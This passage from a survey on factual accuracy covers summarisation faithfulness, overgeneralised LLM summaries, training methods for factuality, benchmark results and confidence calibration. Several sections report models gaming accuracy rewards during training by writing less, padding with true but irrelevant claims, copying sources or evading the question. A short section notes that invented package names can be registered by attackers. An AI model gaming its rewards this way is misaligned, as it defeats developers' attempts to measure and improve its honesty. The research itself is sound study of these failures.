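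Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary. The table also shows results for a version of T5 trained only on the 60% of XSum examples that had passed the same classifier.

| Writer | Classifier approved | Raters found attributable | Raters found salient | Words also in article | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
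| T5, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| T5, reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| T5, reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 17.7 |
| Journalists | not reported | 23.6% | 62.6% | not reported | not reported |

With the weaker penalty for drift, the reward doubled the share of attributable summaries, while the difference from filtering could be due to chance. One reason for filtering's weak result is that it kept too many unattributable examples. If only 23.6% of XSum's references are attributable, at most about 39% of the examples it kept can be attributable.

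The classifier rated 94.7% of the best model's summaries as accurate, but the raters accepted only 56.6%. The classifier was too lenient from the start, and a model trained to score well on it will also learn to make the errors it misses. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

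Some of the improvement came from omitting details. Roit and colleagues studied 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly for the better, and found that 27 had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. Raters seem not to have minded, since they also judged the shorter summaries more salient and concise. But the smallest version of T5 left out too much, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the references.

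Much of the problem may have been peculiar to XSum. On a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, the same classifier approved 94.1% of the summaries from T5 after ordinary training, before any reward was used. But 91% of the words in those summaries also occurred in the posts, which raises the question of whether faithful summarisers simply copy.

### Are the summaries only copying more?

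A system that copies sentences from the article will rarely be unfaithful to it, but abstractive summarisation requires a system to write in its own words. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences depart further from the article's wording. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues that a higher faithfulness score alone does not show that a system has become better at abstractive summarisation.

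"Faithful or Extractive?" (Ladhak et al., 2022) separates real gains in faithfulness from gains that come from copying more of the source. The study measured how faithful a baseline system is at different levels of copying on two datasets. In Gigaword, the system writes a headline from an article's first sentence, and in WikiHow it summarises a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. The study avoided XSum because of problems with its reference summaries. It sorted each dataset's training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of the summary's words that come from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group. Human judgments of 200 outputs per model gave a curve of faithfulness against copying for each dataset, and a new method counts as a real improvement only if it lies above that curve.

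| System on Gigaword | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss truncation beat the system trained on all examples by 3.8 points, but a straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives about 87.8% at the same level of copying. A developer could therefore have done as well by choosing training examples with more copying. Ladhak and colleagues go further and attribute most of the gain to copying, but their figures for Gigaword don't support this, because the curve rises by only about 0.6 points between the two levels of coverage. The system trained on all examples was well below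 the curve, and loss truncation made up most of that gap. With only 200 articles, though, differences of a few points are uncertain.

Their selector generates one summary with each of the four models, scores the summaries with a version of FactCC further trained on their human judgments, and returns the least copied summary that passes. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than those of the system trained on all examples, and copied much less. When people chose the summaries instead of FactCC, 98.0% of those chosen were faithful, at a coverage of 63.6%. So the four summaries usually included a faithful one in fairly original wording, and the difficulty was recognising it.

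Roit and colleagues partly answered the objection by reporting coverage, which rose by six points as attribution doubled. The copied runs of words also stayed short. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of their gain, although they did not plot a curve for XSum.

Some later work still treats new wording itself as a sign of possible hallucination. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, flagged 22 of 50 PEGASUS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles as high hallucination risks because they contained far more new wording than the references. The researchers did not check whether the flagged summaries were unfaithful, so the figure measures paraphrase at least as much as error.

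### Large models and claims that grow broader

People now usually get summaries from general-purpose models, which do not depend on XSum to learn the task. Unsupported content is less common than it was in XSum summaries, but it still occurs. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 check of judges, people rated about a fifth of the long responses as ungrounded. Fan and colleagues found in 2026 that cited sources often failed to support a model's claims. Neither result gives an error rate for everyday summaries.

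Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, cite BBC research that found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries by GPT models and 34% by Gemini. Their own study, in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, concerns an error that involves no invented name or number. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles, and checked whether each conclusion was broader than the original. They counted three kinds of broadening:

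- **Generic claims:** a result about the participants becomes a statement about a whole category of people or treatments.
- **Present tense:** what happened in the study becomes what happens.
- **Recommendations:** a finding becomes advice.

In one example, a trial found that either of two once-weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses and the 26-week period, and replaces the comparison with a placebo with a general claim that the drug is effective and safe.

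Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them more often:

| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee only speculate about the reason. They also suggest, without having tested it, that reinforcement learning may have favoured confident, widely applicable answers because human raters liked them.

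The paper compares three models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. On abstracts, LLaMA 3.3's odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times those of the originals, while the share of broad conclusions rose from 20% to 89% with a plain request.

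The coding is so strict that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a sentence about coffee counts as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. The rates therefore combine trivial changes with serious ones like the dulaglutide summary. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice the abstracts' 20%, and with a sample of 100, a real difference could easily go undetected. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

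### Losing the source's doubt

A summary can also be unfaithful by sounding more certain than its source. This would happen if Ann Petrie had said only that closing the Harwick library "might save £80,000 a year", and the summary read, "Closing the library will save £80,000 a year."

The basic definitions disagree about a summary that says closing the library will save £80,000 a year when the article says only that it might. The summary does not contradict the article, since something that might happen may well happen, so it is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. Yet it adds no new person, place or number, and it looks intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition because it misuses what the article contains. It may even turn out to be true. Chen and colleagues' method would find nothing to replace, and a question-answering check on the amount saved would get £80,000 from both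 texts. None of the artificial errors in FactCC's training data resembles a missing "might". A careful human annotator would reject the summary, because "According to the article, closing the library will save £80,000 a year" is wrong.

Peters and Chin-Yee's results do not show how often this happens, because they coded the scope of claims but not their hedges. They note that the broadened claims often still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so a summary can keep the "may" and omit the 26 weeks.

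The doubt in such a summary is the source's, unlike a chatbot's doubt about its own answer. A model may produce "might save £80,000" every time someone samples it, and so have high internal confidence that this is what Petrie said. However confident it is in its reading, it should keep "might", because dropping the word would present her guess as a fact.

A summary can also distort an article by adding doubt, and an entailment reward does little to prevent this. If an article says that a drug causes liver damage, it also entails that the drug may cause liver damage. A summary with the weaker wording could therefore receive the full reward while leaving a patient with the impression that the danger is uncertain.

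## Factual accuracy in general-purpose language models

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer questions without a source document, so their accuracy depends on what the model has stored or can look up. Developers have tried to reduce errors by giving models access to more facts, training them to favour accurate answers, and changing how they select words.

### Larger models and search

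Larger networks usually store more facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several models by asking them for biographies and counting the claims that a web search supported. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, wrote 24.0 supported claims per biography, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, wrote 10.3. On a set of deliberately hard prompts called Factory, however, only about 22% of each model's claims were supported.

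Those models also differ in their training data, so size may not explain the whole gap. The effect is smaller within one model family. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66.2% of the claims in long answers by the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were wrong, compared with 61.9% for the 8-billion version. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said the model had 3 trillion parameters.

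Search gives a model facts it has not stored. The Facebook chatbots of 2021 searched Wikipedia before every reply, whereas a current assistant usually decides whether to search. The model generates a query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model then answers or searches again. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but many of the pages it cited still did not support its claims.

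Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model with a search engine still needs to detect which facts it lacks. Otherwise it will search for facts it already has, or answer from memory when it should have searched. It also needs a way to handle web pages that contradict its stored information. They cite several studies in which search agents searched far more often than they needed to. A test that scores only the final answer would not reveal these unnecessary searches.

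### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers to add facts can backfire, because training on facts unfamiliar to the model may increase hallucination. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite four studies as evidence of this, including Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

One plausible explanation is that the model learns a habit along with the fact. Suppose the training examples include the question "Who leads Harwick council?" with the answer "Ann Petrie", and she did not appear in the pretraining data. The model may memorise her name, but it may also learn to answer questions about obscure councils by confidently giving a name. It would then do the same for other councils, whether or not it has stored the right names.

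Researchers often train a model on its own best answers, which are more likely to contain facts it already has. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, kept the one with the highest share of supported claims, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% on average across six test sets, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues did much the same with Qwen3-8B, and wrong claims fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. The Llama training also taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering, which may account for part of the difference.

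### Preference training

Fine-tuning shows a model only good answers. Preference training shows it pairs and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this as follows:

1. **Sample answers.** The model writes ten answers to each of about 4,000 factual prompts.
2. **Extract claims.** A program called VeriScore picks out the claims in each answer that someone could verify.
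3. **Score them.** It searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges whether the results support it. The answer's score is the share of supported claims.
4. **Rank pairs.** For each prompt, the researchers take the two answers with the largest difference in score. The scores must differ by more than 10 percentage points, and the lengths by no more than 10%.
5. **Train.** The model learns from the resulting 3,700 pairs.

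The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P_new(better) ÷ P_old(better)) − ln(P_new(worse) ÷ P_old(worse))])

P_old is the probability of an answer before training, P_new is its probability now, β is a fixed setting, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and the better answer becomes twice as likely while the worse one becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

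Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. Without the limit on length, the model could therefore reduce the loss simply by writing less.

Preference training raised precision to 67.8%, and the trained model's answers contained a slightly higher number of supported claims than the original model's. But GPT-4o rated them as less useful, choosing them over the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

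### Rewards for accuracy, and how models exploit them

DPO uses answers collected before training begins. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which scores new answers that the model writes during training. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

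reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer higher than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on usefulness.

They added the last part because models can score well on accuracy without answering the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

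| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and usefulness | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

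The version with the best precision was also the least useful, because it added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version that combined accuracy and usefulness as their main one, and it raised precision by 23.1 points. Both the factual scores and the preferences come from automatic judges rather than human raters.

Other models exploited accuracy rewards by writing less. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a model rewarded only for factual accuracy sharply shortened its answers within a few training steps, and the researchers added a penalty for answers too short to judge. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved passages and are rewarded for the share of their sentences that the passages support. A model can raise that share by copying the passages, writing empty sentences, refusing,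 or giving shorter answers, so the study measures all four.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward. An answer gets 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They expected this to be harder to exploit than a graded score, because padding an answer with true statements cannot make up for a false one.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate on a test of general helpfulness |
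|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

In biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so it mostly left out claims that would have been wrong. The short answers improved largely because the model abstained more.

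Training with this reward produced short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. The checker also looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail about an obscure person can earn the full reward if no retrieved page mentions the subject.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tried to reproduce five such methods, including the three-part reward but not the all-or-nothing one. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME, a preference method from 2024, made biographies more accurate, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, against 51.2% in the original paper.

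Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and gave every version the same tests. In biographies, the original model had a precision of 35.1%, and the version trained with the three-part reward had 34.2%. The version trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision, at 37.4%, but its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average.

These results do not refute the 23-point gain that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported, because the repeat of their method used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also report that 36% of the biographies from that run contained true but irrelevant claims, and treat this as exploitation of the reward. However, every method that wrote long answers produced irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so this reward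 was probably not the cause.

Their study also shows how much such scores depend on the checker. When they verified the same claims against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long text. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so published precision figures based on VeriScore are probably somewhat too low.

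### Changing how a trained model generates text

Some methods change how a model produces its answer without changing its parameters. Researchers developed the best known of these in 2023 and 2024, for models now several generations old. Even the choice of decoding rule mattered in older models, since random sampling nearly doubled GPT-2's hallucination rate in the 2021 study by Dziri and colleagues.

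**Contrasting layers.** A network processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off next-token probabilities at an intermediate layer as well as the last. DoLa, a method by Chuang and colleagues, favours tokens whose probability rises from the intermediate layer to the last. The idea is that earlier layers mostly reflect common word patterns and later ones add stored facts. Suppose the text so far is "Ann Petrie was born in". An intermediate layer gives Leeds 40% and York 10%, while the last layer gives Leeds 40% and York 35%. Ordinary decoding would choose Leeds, but DoLa would choose York because its probability more than tripled.

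Some researchers try to make a model more accurate by steering its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They record the activations for true and false statements, look for a consistent difference, and shift the activations towards the "true" side while the model generates text. This works only if true statements on many subjects produce similar activations. Yona and colleagues doubt that they do, and cite several studies in which detectors trained on one set of statements worked poorly on others.

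In chain-of-verification, a self-verification method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its claims, answers them, and revises the draft. One question might be "Where was Ann Petrie born?" The model is less likely to repeat an error if it answers the question without seeing the draft. But if it has learned the wrong birthplace, it will probably give the same wrong answer again.

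These methods depend on some internal difference between right and wrong answers, and that difference is only moderately reliable. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 study that sampled answers repeatedly and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this signal scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. A self-check based on such a signal would catch many errors, but it would miss others and reject some correct answers.

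### Whether longer reasoning raises or lowers error rates

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to check their facts. Early results suggested that this made them less accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly:

| | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
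| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

As the judge, GPT-4o nevertheless chose the reasoning models' answers more often, by 55% to 45% for DeepSeek and 68% to 32% for Qwen. A developer who relied on its judgments could have missed the loss of accuracy.

OpenAI's o3 attracted attention in 2025 for its hallucination rate. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, it hallucinated 33% of the time in one of the company's tests, twice the rate of o1. It also made more claims in total, both right and wrong. Since o1 was also a reasoning model, this comparison provides little evidence about how reasoning itself affects hallucination.

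There are several possible explanations. *KnowRL* (2025) suggests that one small mistake can lead to others in a long chain of reasoning, and that models guess because lucky guesses are rewarded. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that developers trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code. Yona and colleagues argue that training rewards a model for reaching an answer, so it produces reasoning to justify one when it should have stopped. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes using a checker to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence, and rewarding the model for supported steps as well as for a correct answer.

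None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of reasoning length, because the paired models also differed in training. During training with the three-part reward, the chains of reasoning grew much longer, yet precision rose from 55.9% after fine-tuning to 68.1%. The resulting reasoning relied on techniques such as synthesis, summary and comparison, whereas reasoning about mathematics and code relies more on self-verification and backtracking.

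Some newer models can run at different levels of effort, which allows a better comparison. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5 an accuracy of 61% and an index of 37 at its highest setting, and 60% and 35 one level below. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, about 24% and 25%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and 56% at the next. These differences are tiny, and both settings use a lot of reasoning, but the extra reasoning does not seem to have made these models less accurate. The earlier losses were therefore probably due more to what the training rewarded than to the length of the reasoning.

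### Where current models stand

Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the original questions, which were easier overall. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is below the top three, which means it answered at most about half the questions correctly.

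Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own report. According to the same notes, it answered 12.1% of questions in twelve languages incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared. The FACTS results for o3 and GPT-5 date from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

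Developers also test their models on more ordinary requests, where errors are much rarer. AIgazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. On prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of the claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

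These rates are far lower than those on AA-Omniscience because the benchmark's questions are harder than most people's requests. Someone who asks about rare facts will see a much higher error rate than the system card reports.

OpenAI's latest report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives factual error less prominence. It opens with seven main points about the model's safety, on subjects such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none of them is about false statements. Nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had configured the original test wrongly.

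Progress has been slower on one narrow kind of error, in which models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Programmers install these packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register a name that a model has made up and upload malware under it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five recent models on the same roughly 40,000 programming prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024.

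| Model | Invented names, share of all packages mentioned | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% |

In the earlier study, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, and commercial models averaged 5.2%. The best rate has therefore not improved. Open models, which averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, may have caught up, but the new group includes only one, DeepSeek V3.2.

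The comparison may be biased in favor of the newer models. Their figures come from a revision dated November 2026, which checked names against the live registries and excluded some correct code that earlier versions had counted as errors. These changes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. If the 2024 study made some of the same mistakes, its models' true rates were lower than it reported.

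All five models invented the same 104 names, which would make those names attractive to an attacker. Outsiders have registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. An assistant could catch most of these errors by looking up each name in the registry before suggesting it, but this would not help once an attacker had registered the name.

### Storing more facts, or knowing which ones are stored

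Yona and colleagues claim that most gains on factual questions have come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at recognising which facts they have stored. The claim is limited to short questions with clear answers and to models without search tools. As evidence, they plot many models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models answer nearly every question and make many errors, and those that frequently abstain often give fewer correct answers too.

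That plot shows models at one point in time, so it can't show where gains over time came from. AA-Omniscience is a better test because it reports both accuracy and how often models answer when they should have abstained. In the table below, the right answers for Gemini 4 Carbon and most of the figures for wrong answers and hallucination rates are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could shift them by a point or two.

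| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 39% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Updated | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Updated | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The first three rows support the claim. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5's accuracy as 26 points higher than Grok 4's and its share of wrong answers as 17 points lower. But when Fable 5 did not have the right answer, it was almost as likely as Grok 4 to give a wrong one. If Grok 4 had matched Fable 5's accuracy of 65% and kept its own hallucination rate, it would have answered 64% of the other 35% of questions wrongly. That is 22% of all questions, the same share as Fable 5. Greater knowledge can therefore account for the whole reduction in wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which Artificial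 Analysis lists at 56% accuracy, was also more accurate than Grok 4, but it gave just as many wrong answers because it hardly ever abstained.

Gemini 4 Carbon does not fit this pattern. It was tested on harder questions than Gemini 3 Pro and was only slightly more accurate, but it gave about an eighth as many wrong answers. Carbon left about 37% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. If it had chosen those at random, it would have needed to be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly to get 59% right, and no model comes close to that. So it must be fairly good at recognising which questions it can't answer. This ability may not be new, since Gemini 3 Pro may have had a similar internal signal and answered anyway.

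Results with the all-or-nothing reward are more direct evidence that training can reduce errors without adding facts. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the reward cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. Training had added no noticeable knowledge, but it had made the model much better at choosing when to answer. Even so, when the trained model could decline to answer, 60% of the answers it gave were wrong.

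The claim therefore fits the leading models up to the summer of 2026, but the results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen3-8B suggest that developers had left much of the other kind of improvement untried.

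## Matching the wording of an answer to its chance of being right

A model that can identify its doubtful answers can give them with a warning, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Virgil van Dijk," instead of withholding them. The warning helps a reader only if answers that carry it are wrong more often than answers that don't.

Linguistic confidence is the degree of certainty or doubt that an answer's wording conveys. "Obviously, it's Paris" has high linguistic confidence, and "I don't know, but maybe Paris" has low linguistic confidence. Mielke and colleagues use "linguistic calibration" to mean the match between an answer's linguistic confidence and its chance of being correct. They adapted the idea from research on networks that output their confidence as a number, which is easier to check.

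### Calibration and discrimination

If a network gives 100 answers with a confidence of 80% each, about 80 of them should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the same condition at every level of confidence p:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can test this for every p with a limited number of answers. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

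ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches a percentage to each answer. With three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 20 | 20% | 5 (25%) | 5 points | 1 point |
| 34–66% | 30 | 50% | 12 (40%) | 10 points | 3 points |
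| 67–100% | 50 | 90% | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 10 points |

The ECE is 14 points, or 0.14, but it depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all 100 answers, the average confidence would be 64% and the share correct 52%, so the ECE would fall to 0.12. It would fall because the model's slight underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

A network can become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error rate of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% while its probability estimates got worse.

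Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless to a reader. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and adds "I'm 60% sure" to every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the share correct are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. But the percentage doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues use this case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

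The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. The 0.79 average for repeated sampling is an AUROC. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 90%, 70% and 60%, and two incorrect ones have 80% and 40%. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher score in four, so the AUROC is 0.67. The model whose confidence is always 60% ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

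AUROC does not measure calibration. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.67, although the model's confidence in its best answer would then be only 9%. Yona and colleagues find that most published methods score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

Ordinary wording is harder to score, because "I'm not sure, but" does not stand for any agreed percentage. Mielke and colleagues therefore sorted replies by how confident they sounded and counted the correct ones in each group. (*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares the wording with the model's internal confidence instead, a goal now called faithful uncertainty.)

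### BlenderBot's answers to trivia questions

The BlenderBot study first appeared in December 2020 as *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, and a journal published a revised version in 2022. The researchers asked BlenderBot closed-book TriviaQA questions and paid annotators to label each reply in two ways.

- **Confidence:** the reply admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty, or answers confidently.
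- **Correctness:** the reply gives no answer or an absurd one, gives a plausible wrong answer, gives the right answer with false additions, or gives the right answer without them.

Replies that ignored the question got a separate label. For the main results, the researchers counted a right answer with false additions as correct. When asked which city the White Stripes and Kid Rock come from, BlenderBot gave a reply that annotators labeled "correct". It placed Kid Rock in Detroit, which was the expected answer, but the White Stripes in Jacksonville, Florida.

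Annotators found it much easier to judge whether a reply was right than how confident it sounded. In a sample with three annotators per reply, all three agreed on correctness for 94% of replies, but on the confidence label for only 44%. Many replies began with an admission of ignorance and then gave an answer anyway, partly because BlenderBot had a minimum reply length. One reply to a question about sharpening knives began "It is called a whetstone" and expressed no doubt, yet all three annotators labelled it uncertain. The labels are more reliable for separating confident replies from all others than for separating uncertainty from ignorance.

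On the 3,793 questions in the final test, BlenderBot was right 4.8% of the time. Annotators labeled 28% of its answers confident, and an automatic classifier labeled 29% confident. Only 13.7% of the confident answers were correct.

### Adding a calibrator and control tokens

Mielke and colleagues then built a system that rewrites BlenderBot's replies to suit their chance of being right:

1. They trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict whether a reply is correct. Its input is the set of numbers that BlenderBot computes internally while processing the question and its own answer. The training data consisted of BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 TriviaQA questions, and a reply counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers.
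2. They fine-tuned BlenderBot on its original conversations and on correct replies drawn from 25,000 trivia questions. Each question came with a control token, as in CTRL, that marked the reply as ignorant, uncertain or confident. After this training, the choice of token changed how confident a new reply sounded.
3. Changing the token often changed the answer too, so they fine-tuned the model again. This time the input also contained BlenderBot's original reply and a token that showed whether the new reply should have the same content or different content.
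4. In use, BlenderBot writes a reply and the calibrator estimates its chance of being right. If the estimate is above 37.5%, the system adds the token for confidence, and otherwise the token for uncertainty. The fine-tuned model then rewrites the reply, with its content token set to "same".

The control tokens worked well. Annotators judged 96% of the replies written with the confident token to be confident, compared with about 1% of those written with either of the other two tokens. After the second fine-tuning stage, 88% of BlenderBot's correct answers stayed correct when the researchers forced confident wording, compared with 57% after the first stage alone.

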